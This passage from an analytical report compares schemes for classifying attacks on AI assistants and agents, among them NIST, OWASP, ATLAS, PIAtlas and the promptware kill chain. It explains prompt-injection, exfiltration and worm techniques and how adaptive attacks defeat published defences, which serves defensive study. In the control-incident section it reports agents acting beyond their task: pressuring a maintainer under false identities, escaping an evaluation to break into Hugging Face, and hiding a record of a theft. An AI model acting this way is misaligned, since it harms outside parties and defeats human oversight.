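where each letter is 0 for no effect, 0.22 for a low one and 0.56 for a high one. Microsoft's ratings give 0.66 and the NVD's give 0.56. The rest of the calculation adjusts for scope and for how easy the flaw is to exploit. Starting from the NVD's 7.5, a low integrity rating alone would raise the score to 8.2, a change of scope alone would raise it to 8.6, and the two together give 9.3. Most of the gap therefore comes from scope.

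The formula also treats the three properties alike, so swapping their ratings leaves the total unchanged. The Copilot flaw that allowed tampering is rated as having a high integrity impact and no confidentiality impact, and it scores 7.5, as EchoLeak does in the NVD. A reader who has only the totals can't tell theft from tampering. The separate ratings show that difference, but not which property the attacker broke first.

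The record describes the technique in a separate field, and that description has changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy at Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the weakness as command injection. The current record uses a broader category that covers injection into any downstream component.

### Do vulnerability scores tell attacks apart?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether conventional scores distinguish attacks on language models. They collected 56 published attacks, eight in each of seven groups: white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, membership inference and poisoning. They scored every attack with CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. Microsoft's DREAD averages five ratings out of 10. The OWASP Risk Rating, from a web security group, multiplies likelihood by impact. SSVC gives a decision about how urgently to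 act instead of a number.

Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI) rated each factor, and the researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning. They then measured how much the ratings varied. For numerical factors they used the standard deviation divided by the mean. For categories they used entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of attacks in category *i*. Entropy is zero if every attack falls into the same category.

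Many factors hardly varied across the 56 attacks. One CVSS factor records whether an attacker can strike over a network or needs to be closer to the machine, and its value was "network" for 55 of them. Its entropy was about 0.13 bits, compared with 2 bits if the four possible values were equally common. In SSVC, 53 attacks had the same status, a published demonstration with no known use by real attackers. DREAD's damage ratings varied by less than 10 per cent in five of the seven groups.

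The CVSS ratings for the three properties varied between groups of attacks but barely within them. All eight extraction attacks were rated as having a high effect on confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability. Five scored 6.8 and three scored 8.6, differing only in how complex the raters thought the attack was. White-box jailbreaks were rated as having a high effect on integrity and a low effect on confidentiality. CVSS has no category for misuse, so the raters had to count bypassing a refusal under another category.

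Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scores are inadequate for these attacks and call for new ones that include success rates, misinformation and loss of trust. Their results support a weaker conclusion. The separate ratings distinguish an attack that steals data from one that corrupts output, but they don't rank eight ways of stealing data. Those eight may have similar effects, in which case their scores should vary little. Averaging three raters' scores and rounding the result also reduces variation by moving scores towards the middle.

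The raters are a further weakness. When GPT-4o disagreed with the other two systems about whether jailbreaks affect integrity, the researchers asked it leading questions until it changed its answer, so the three opinions weren't independent. The researchers also tried the method on nine older software flaws with official ratings. The AI systems matched the official CVSS ratings exactly for seven of them, but the SSVC ratings for only one. (There are arithmetical slips too. Four white-box jailbreaks have identical CVSS ratings, yet three score 7.5 and the fourth 7.1.)

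A more basic difficulty is that CVSS was designed to score a flaw in a particular product, whereas most of the 56 attacks are general techniques. The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the assistant can read and where it can send data. Prompt injection in general therefore has no meaningful score, although EchoLeak does because it concerns a specific product, Copilot.

### Chains that cross from one system to another

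EchoLeak's steps all served one theft from one company. Other chains connect attacks on different systems, sometimes months apart.

An attacker might extract a model, test thousands of jailbreaks on the copy without the developer seeing them, and then submit only the successful ones to the original. The extraction would count as a privacy compromise and the jailbreak as misuse enablement.

It's unclear how often this happens. The attacker may not need a stolen copy, since some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones. The developer might also have trouble recognising the chain. It would see many odd queries in March and a successful jailbreak from a different account in June, perhaps by someone who had bought the copy, and would probably record them as two incidents.

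Self-spreading injections produce longer chains. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, spread from one email assistant to the next and could also steal data and send spam. Later worms spread in other ways. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an instruction that an infected agent passes on to other agents and saves in its own configuration, so that it loads at every start. One obstacle to spreading is that a model may reword the instruction when passing it on.

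In such a chain, the damage to one system gives the attacker the capability he needs to attack the next. When the first assistant sends the malicious text, its integrity has failed, and the attacker now controls content in the mailbox of a second person, whose address he may never have known. If each infected assistant infects three more, one email leads to 121 infected assistants after four rounds (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81).

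*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in LLM agent systems. If an assistant may obey whatever it reads, permission to read an untrusted message can be enough to compromise it. Security engineers usually assume that writing is the greater threat to integrity, so they restrict who may change a file.

Classifying an attack by NIST's four goals doesn't show whether it spreads. A worm may steal data, plant false answers or fill mail servers until they stop working. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) therefore makes propagation a separate dimension of its classification. This seems right, because we can infer little about an attack's purpose from how it spreads.

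### Three rules for labelling

An organisation that counts incidents could label each by the attacker's final goal, by the first property broken or by every property affected. The rules give different answers for the three chains:

| Chain | Final goal | First property | Every property |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Privacy | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Extraction followed by a jailbreak | Misuse | Privacy | Privacy, integrity, misuse |
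| Email worm that steals data | Privacy | Integrity | Integrity, privacy, perhaps availability |

(The second row includes integrity because a successful jailbreak nearly always violates that too. For convenience, the table treats misuse as a property.)

The effect is larger over many incidents. Suppose a company records 100 successful attacks. Injections make an assistant leak data in 40 of them, give a false answer in 20, and stop answering in 10. Another 20 are jailbreaks by users, and in the last 10 a user extracts memorised training data with ordinary queries.

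| Label | By final goal | By first property | By every property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Integrity | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Privacy | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Misuse | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 170 |

Labelling an attack by its final goal is closest to NIST's definitions, which depend on what the attacker seeks. It gives a sensible picture of the harm, but hides 70 of the 90 cases in which the system first failed its objectives. It also requires a judgement about intent, and an investigator who finds a worm that both stole mail and overloaded a server may not know which effect the attacker wanted. The final goal may also lie outside the AI system, such as using stolen data for blackmail, so the rule has to use the last property of the system that the attack compromised.

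If the company labels each attack by the first property compromised, nearly all of them will fall under integrity, because an injection usually works by making the system serve the wrong person, whatever happens next. The count would show that the company has an injection problem, but a manager reading it would think attackers had compromised privacy 10 times when they had done so 50 times.

Counting every property avoids both faults, but the total no longer equals the number of incidents. The count also omits the order of events and depends on how far the investigation went. For example, ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that a hidden instruction in an email could make the agent send data from the inbox to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers,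 so the victim's browser and her company's monitoring software might have no record of it. An investigator who found only the malicious email would record an integrity violation and miss the confidentiality violation.

It is probably best to record the sequence, such as "integrity, then privacy", and mark any step that the attacker attempted but didn't complete. Unlike a single label, this record preserves the sequence, and anyone can work out the other three counts from it. The company should separately record how many systems each attack reached, or a worm with 121 victims could appear as either one incident or 121.

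A well-designed scheme can still give one attack several labels. Damianakis and Psounis classify injections by how attackers construct them, and found that real attacks usually combine several techniques. They treat the combinations as a feature of the attacks themselves.

### The promptware kill chain

Another option is to classify an attack by the stages it passes through. Security analysts call such a sequence a kill chain. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, propose one for "promptware", their name for prompts that work like malware. The table applies its seven stages to EchoLeak and Morris II, following their analysis:

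| Stage | What the attacker achieves | EchoLeak | Morris II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets instructions into the model's input | Email | Email |
| Privilege escalation | Gets past a restriction on the model | Automatic mixing of retrieved text | Role-play jailbreak |
| Reconnaissance | Has the model look for useful data and tools | No | No |
| Persistence | Keeps the instructions available for later sessions | Stored email | Stored email |
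| Command and control | Sends the hijacked system new orders | No | No |
| Lateral movement | Reaches other users or systems | No | Copies itself |
| Action on objective | Does the intended damage | Data theft | Data theft and spam |

The order differs from a conventional kill chain, in which attackers study a target before they break in. An injected prompt can make the model do the reconnaissance after the break-in, so the attacker may not need to know in advance which application will read his web page. Some stages also depend on others. For example, the attacker can't keep sending new instructions unless his first ones persist and the application fetches text from the internet.

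The kill chain adds information that NIST's goals leave out. EchoLeak and Morris II both compromise privacy, but only Morris II, a worm, spreads. The goals are still needed to tell some attacks apart, because the last stage of the kill chain covers theft, fraud, physical effects and running an attacker's code. An attack on Google Assistant that began with a calendar invitation went through the same five stages as Morris II, but ended with control of smart-home devices and covert surveillance through video calls.

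Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. (That makes 22 in the table, but the count is "at least 21" in the abstract and "at least 15" in the introduction.) No attack passed through more than five stages, and only two gave the attacker continuing control through prompts alone.

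These figures show that long chains are possible, but they are weak evidence that real attacks are getting longer. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and many were demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to make each one more elaborate than the last. The increase from 58 to 71 per cent between the last two periods is also small for samples of 12 and 21.

Brodt and colleagues say attackers may skip or merge stages, and they offer the scheme as a tool for structured thinking. They acknowledge that the boundaries between stages can be unclear. For example, they define the second stage, privilege escalation, as jailbreaking, but their entry for EchoLeak at that stage is Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved text with internal data, a feature of the product's design. Another analyst might reasonably count three stages in EchoLeak instead of four.

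Brodt and colleagues also differ from NIST on getting past a restriction, which NIST treats as a goal in its own right and their kill chain usually treats as a step towards something else, such as stealing data. Both descriptions can be accurate. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to obtain a phishing email has got what he wanted from the system, while the jailbreak in Morris II serves only to make the rest of the worm work.

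Promptware acts on a model that is already in use, so the kill chain has no stage for poisoning training data. An analyst who found a backdoor in a supplier's model would still need NIST's categories to describe what the attacker was trying to do.

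## How do other schemes classify the same attacks?

Suppose the analyst's assistant can read her mail and send messages. An attacker emails her a passage formatted like a notice from the assistant's software. In it, the attacker claims that the finance director has approved the release of the draft quarterly results and asks for the file to be sent to an outside address. When the analyst asks for a summary of her inbox, the assistant reads the email and sends the file. NIST would class this as a privacy compromise because the attacker wanted restricted information.

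Other schemes sort the same attack by something other than its goal. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes one list of weaknesses in applications built on language models and another for agents. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, records what attackers try to achieve at each step and how they do it. Wang and Luan ask whether data affects a model or a model affects data. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by how the attacker wrote them, in a taxonomy called PIAtlas. An analyst could label the email as follows:

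| Scheme | Label | Question |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Privacy compromise | What did the attacker want? |
| OWASP, language-model list | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency | What was weak in the application? |
| OWASP, agentic list | Agent goal hijack, tool misuse | What was weak in the agent? |
| MITRE ATLAS | Initial access, execution, exfiltration | What did the attacker do at each step? |
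| Survey of data and models | Data to model | What acted on what? |
| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation, structural spoofing, social engineering | How did the attacker write the text? |

### OWASP's two lists

The email attack falls under the top three entries in OWASP's August 2026 list for language-model applications, because the assistant obeyed text in an email, disclosed a file, and had permission to send files outside the company without asking anyone. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the other seven entries cover risks from suppliers, poisoned data or models, runaway use of resources, misinformation, leaks of system prompts and other hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical representations used to search documents, and careless handling of a model's output.

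These entries mix causes with effects, but OWASP arranges them in three rings, as described in DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026). The outer ring holds ways into the system, such as injection and poisoning. The middle ring holds weaknesses that let an attack go further, such as excessive agency. The centre holds three kinds of damage: disclosure of confidential data, excessive use of resources, and misinformation.

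The centre roughly matches NIST's privacy, availability and integrity, but it has no counterpart to misuse enablement. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a phishing email therefore does none of its three kinds of damage. Unlike NIST's integrity, misinformation doesn't obviously cover an unwanted action such as marking an email as read, but it does cover a model misleading people without any attacker.

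OWASP based 75 per cent of its ranking on a vote of practitioners and the rest on 6,639 recorded incidents, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection came first although few of the incidents involved it. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defence effect", in which companies work so hard to block injections that few successful ones reach the databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful injections were rare for other reasons, or if the databases recorded a stolen file but not the email that carried the injection.

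The project's leaders say that once a model has tools, memory and downstream effects, the risk belongs on the agentic list of December 2025. The analyst's assistant can send mail, so the attack belongs on that list, where one label that fits is agent goal hijack. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises this as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions, and OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as an example. Tool misuse also fits, because the assistant used a legitimate mail tool to send the file to a thief.

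The two lists overlap somewhat. Excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power to act, is still third on the list for models that are supposed to be only components, so a company that counts incidents by OWASP entry needs a rule for choosing the list. Neither list shows what the attacker wanted, since an agent whose goal has been hijacked might leak a file, delete it or change a figure in it.

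### Steps and directions

In ATLAS, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, and a technique is how the attacker does it. In the email example, getting the text into the mailbox is initial access, having the assistant follow it is execution, and sending the file out is exfiltration. An investigator can check each step for evidence. Like the kill chain for promptware, ATLAS records the order of the steps, which a single label omits.

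The attacker's final purpose is harder to identify from ATLAS's tactics. An attack that makes a system unavailable and one that corrupts its output can both end in the tactic called "impact". ATLAS separates the two only at the level of techniques, whereas NIST makes this distinction first.

In Wang and Luan's survey, the injection fits the data-to-model class, which covers inputs that make a model disregard its restrictions, along with poisoning and harmful fine-tuning. This grouping hides a practical difference between injections and poisoning, since only poisoning changes the model's parameters. The survey's model-to-data class covers attacks that recover training data or test whether a record was in it. The theft of the draft results fits neither class well, because the results were never in the training data.

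The directions are more useful for showing how attacks affect one another. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning made membership inference easier, and work in which a backdoor made later model extraction less effective. They also include attacks from data to data, such as removing an image's ownership watermark. An attacker can do this without involving a generative model, so it does not clearly fit any of NIST's four goals.

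### PIAtlas and the case for a single axis

Damianakis and Psounis object that most schemes sort attacks by several criteria at once. If a scheme had categories for email attacks, role-play and data theft, one injection could belong to all three, and a tester might try many emails but only one way of wording them. An attacker can change the topic, the channel and much of the wording while keeping the same basic construction. PIAtlas therefore classifies attacks only by construction, meaning how the text is built, regardless of what it requests or how it reaches the model.

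The authors derive their classes from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and the attacker can change that part without changing the request:

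| Class | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Presenting the transfer as a step in the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitating a notice from the assistant's software |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | Writing the request in another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming the finance director's approval |
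| Scenario framing | The situation | Claiming that the assistant is in a test mode |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding it to ask for confirmation |

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each label applies to a stretch of text, so a whole attack can have several. Small differences can change the label. For example, a claim of authority is social engineering in ordinary prose but structural spoofing in a fake system tag.

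Damianakis and Psounis describe the six classes as a heuristic and give criteria for revising them. A new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, and it can't just be a technique within one. It must also appear in at least three independent sources and require a different kind of defence.

### The corpus and its labels

To test the scheme, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Many of these attacks failed. In two competitions that contributed to the corpus, only about 2 per cent of distinct submissions achieved their objective.

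Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 records, about 2 per cent of the corpus. Of these, 4,663 were attack templates from 13 benchmarks. The other 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. The model had to quote the words that justified each label, and more than 99.5 per cent of the quotations appeared verbatim in the record.

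The first author then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's labels or the records' sources. Agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques on micro-F1, a measure of overlap between sets of labels that runs from 0 to 1. However, he helped to design the taxonomy, and nobody tested whether an outsider would apply it the same way. High agreement on classes is also easier to reach than it looks, because every injection contains an instruction. Instruction manipulation therefore accounts for about half of all class labels in the benchmark set, and he and the model would hardly ever disagree about it.

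The labels show a large difference between the benchmarks and the competition:

| Class | Benchmark templates | Competition sample |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

People who faced a live defence disguised the source and hid the request far more often than benchmark designers did. Sorting the attacks by NIST's goals would not show this difference, because nearly all of these attackers may have had the same goal. But the finding comes from one competition about email, and most submissions failed, so the percentages mainly show what attackers tried rather than what worked.

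Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether an encoding model, which converts text into lists of numbers, places similarly constructed attacks close together. They told the model to represent construction instead of subject matter, then grouped the benchmark templates without using the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, compared with 0.36 without the instruction.

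They take this as evidence that much of the construction can be recovered from the text. But grouping the templates by benchmark alone scored 0.40, so part of the agreement comes from each benchmark's style. Two templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques fell into the same group only 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for random pairs. The software mostly matched templates by construction when the same people had written both.

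### Forty-four earlier schemes

As a further test, Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels. They matched 779 to at least one PIAtlas class. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the channel, and none required a seventh class.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because under PIAtlas's rules a text that fits no other category still counts as instruction manipulation, so the scheme can label any injection. A better test would be to look for a change to the text that makes models more likely to comply but fits none of the six descriptions.

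The comparison is more convincing as a list of gaps in other schemes. Only eight of the 29 schemes in the main comparison have a category for structural spoofing, which three-quarters of the competition sample used. ATLAS has one, but NIST and OWASP do not. NIST's omission is understandable because its labels were not meant to describe an attack's wording. Damianakis and Psounis describe the scheme as organised by objective and capability.

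### What PIAtlas leaves out

PIAtlas excludes the attacker's goal, how the text is delivered, and how the attacker found it. It also excludes poisoned training data, images and sounds that manipulate a model without containing a readable instruction, and jailbreaks where there is no trusted instruction to override.

If the attacker rewrote his email to make the assistant mark a deadline message as read, and changed nothing else, NIST's label would change from privacy compromise to integrity violation, but the PIAtlas labels would stay the same. The two schemes therefore describe independent facts about an attack, and an incident report could include both.

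Excluding delivery is a more serious limitation. PIAtlas gives EchoLeak's email two labels, instruction manipulation and social engineering, because the email presented its instructions as routine steps for a human reader and used compliance as a pretext. Neither label covers the image address that carried the data out through an approved Microsoft service. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 disclosed incidents and found that none needed more than three classes, but they acknowledge that many of the attacks worked because of how they were delivered. PIAtlas may therefore leave out the more interesting part of the attacks that have most alarmed companies.

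### Was NIST first to classify by objective?

Wang, Walter and colleagues' 2025 survey sorts attacks into privacy, integrity, availability and misuse, almost the same categories as NIST's. The email would fall under privacy. The survey claims to be the first to organise attacks on language models by objective, but NIST's January 2024 edition had already classified attacks on generative AI under availability, integrity, privacy and abuse, and the basic idea is much older.

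A narrower claim might hold, since NIST also covers image generators and predictive models, while the survey covers only language models. The agreement between the two is some evidence that the categories are useful, but it isn't independent evidence, because both start from the standard computer security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

### Misuse of systems that work

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a taxonomy from Google DeepMind, instead classifies misuse by what people do. It sorts about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024 by tactic, such as impersonating a person or fabricating evidence, and also records aims such as fraud and influencing public opinion. A smaller group of tactics covers attacks on the AI systems themselves, and the email would belong in that group.

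Most of the incidents involved no such attack. People with little technical skill used widely available tools for their ordinary functions. If a fraudster clones a voice with software that has no safeguards, the act counts as impersonation in the DeepMind taxonomy but falls outside NIST's, because he circumvented no restriction. The DeepMind scheme is therefore the better guide to how generative AI harms the public, although it depends on what journalists noticed. It is less useful to engineers, because a system that worked as designed may have no flaw to fix.

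### Failures without an attacker

The company could lose the same file even if nobody had sent the malicious email. For example, the analyst might ask her assistant to have the draft results checked, and it might send them to an outside accountant it found on the web. NIST's four goals don't apply to this case because there is no attacker.

The *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, which found that 95 per cent involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's chatbots and agents, so the share may be different now.

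On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance on agents that go beyond their instructions. The agencies call such an event an "SI control incident". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov. The guidance has ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

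According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action, so actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed. The malicious email therefore doesn't cause a control incident, but the unprompted message to the accountant might be one if it was significant enough and broke a limit the company had set.

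A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 gives a clearer example. Agents working on a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary products fail.

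The same event can also be a control incident for one organisation and a cyberattack for another. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models escaped an evaluation that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had to ask why its agents had exceeded their task, and Hugging Face had to remove an intruder. NIST's attack taxonomy doesn't cover either organisation's incident well, because nobody had attacked the agents and the target was an ordinary computer system.

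The guidance has drawn two objections, both from people whose companies sell security products. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga complains that the guidance leaves out actions caused by injection and offers little to outside organisations that agents harm. He counts about 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and says that about half reached an outside party. His complaint about victims seems fair, but the one about injection is weaker, since a document can reasonably cover one cause and leave injection to existing practice on cyberattacks.

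The other objection is that investigators may not know the cause when they have to act. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays this argument from an expert at BeyondTrust, who points out that an investigator starts with an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. The log might show only that the assistant sent the draft results to a stranger. Until someone finds the malicious email or establishes that there wasn't one, the company can't tell whether it had a privacy compromise or a control incident. Some cases are also mixed. If the email contained only an instruction to send the file, and the assistant also deleted its record of sending it, the attacker instructed the theft but perhaps not the concealment.

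NIST may divide its general incident response guidance in a similar way. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. NIST has set no deadline. Under that plan, the same part could cover both a jailbreak that produces a phishing email and an agent's accidental leak, although NIST's attack taxonomy lists misuse alongside theft and sabotage.

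## What does the classification tell a defender?

A company can defend its AI assistant by blocking an attacker's technique, or by limiting how much any technique can damage a particular system property. For example, it might scan incoming email for injected instructions. It might also let the assistant send mail only to colleagues, so that an injection the scanner misses still can't make the assistant send the draft results to a stranger.

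The attacker goals in NIST's classification are more useful for limiting damage than for choosing a detector. Each goal corresponds to a kind of loss, but an attacker can use the same injection technique to pursue all four.

### Blocking a technique or limiting the damage

Detectors for planted instructions and training that makes a model rank instructions by their source both target an attack technique. Either can help against several attacker goals at once, because the model has to obey the planted text before it stalls, misleads the user, leaks a file or writes a phishing email. Text that gets past the defence can therefore serve any of these goals.

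Suppose a company receives 1,000 malicious emails in a year, 250 for each of the attackers' four goals. A detector that catches 95 per cent of them stops about 950. If attackers switch to a wording it always misses, it stops none, and the company is exposed to all four kinds of damage. A rule that the assistant can only email colleagues would stop many of the 250 thefts and few of the other attacks, but new wording wouldn't weaken it.

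The company therefore needs different limits for different goals:

| Goal | A limit that doesn't depend on the technique | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | A budget for tokens, tool calls and spending | The assistant refuses to answer, which costs almost nothing |
| Integrity violation | No permission to delete files or make payments | The assistant reports a false figure |
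| Privacy compromise | Access to fewer files, and a list of approved recipients | Data leaves through an approved service, as in EchoLeak |
| Misuse enablement | No access to tools that a misuser would need | The user only wanted forbidden text |

Misuse is the hardest to limit in this way because the harmful result is often the text itself. A provider can check the output, but usually needs another model to do so, and an attacker may be able to get harmful output past that model too.

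Simple permissions can also be too broad. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system is allowed to send email, an injection can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences with methods that adjusted each new attempt based on earlier results. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

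Two of the defences changed only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate was 2 per cent for fixed attacks and 96 per cent for adaptive ones.

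Detectors did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the four the researchers tested, and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful and didn't clearly try to override the user's request. One presented deleting a file as a step required by company policy. A detector strict enough to block such texts would also have blocked many more harmless messages. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

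Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text. The attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know about this check, and 95 per cent when the attacker did and could write text that had different effects in the two runs.

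More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

These results show that the defences could be broken, but not how easily. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, and gave the automated search each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. They also used different tests for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later compared defences on one small model and found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, with the best attack's success rate, averaged across defences, rising from 21.7 per cent to 41.8 per cent.

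Models have improved since then, but the gap remains. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that some recent Gemini and Claude models fail against fewer than 1 per cent of attacks replayed from Gray Swan's public competition. They then tested several models with a new automated attacker. Its strongest version sometimes got even the most robust models to follow planted instructions, and every model became much less resistant as the attacker became more capable. The attacker only had to cause a harmless tool call that the user hadn't requested, so a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising a dangerous action. The researchers had also switched off Gemini's external protections, which might have stopped some of the attacks.

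### A check outside the model

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and let an automated attacker try to extract them. Five defences that relied on a model's judgement failed after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks each. The sixth defence protected only the text of the system prompt. It was a filter in ordinary code that blocked any response containing that text, and it leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each.

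The filter checks only the answer, so it works however the attacker words the request. But the filter and the researchers' count of leaks both relied on searching for exact text, so both could have missed a password that the model spelled backwards. The result is therefore good evidence that the filter stops exact copies, but weak evidence that it stops leaks in general.

The experiment also gives some support for layering weaker defences. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks revealed something, but none revealed a secret. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security tools, nevertheless conclude that developers must enforce security in application code. They also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts where possible, which protects the secrets better than any filter.

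### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits what an agent can do after it reads malicious text. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL uses two models to separate the agent's choice of actions from its handling of untrusted data.

Suppose the analyst asks her assistant to email a firm's latest cash-flow figure to her manager. A privileged model reads her request and writes a program that finds the firm's report, extracts the figure and sends it. A quarantined model, which can't use tools, reads the report and returns the figure. An instruction hidden in the report can affect what the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks those labels before a tool uses the data.

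This protects the agent's actions and the user's data better than it protects the accuracy of an answer. A planted document can still make the quarantined model return a false figure, which the program will send to the manager. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks that only change text. Some data can also leak indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error. Damianakis and Psounis similarly observe that the guarantees of the strongest designs of this kind cover only an agent's actions and the movement of its data.

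CaMeL also makes the agent less useful, though estimates of how much vary widely. Narisetty and colleagues cite the original evaluation on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that CAISI used. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

But an agent can plan most AgentDojo tasks in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan after reading something. It introduced 60 tasks that all require this, and included helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. CaMeL lost much more of its usefulness on these tasks than on AgentDojo's. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that in the *AgentDyn* tests no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL also completed no tasks on any model, so the assistant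 was unavailable even without an attack.

The security policies may account for much of this trade-off. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) repeated the AgentDojo tests with CaMeL's policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply. With the checks off, 138 of 141 injections of one type succeeded against one model, so separating the two models was not enough to stop that type of attack. According to *AutoDojo*, CaMeL needs detailed policies for each set of tools, so a company that adopts it would have to write and maintain them.

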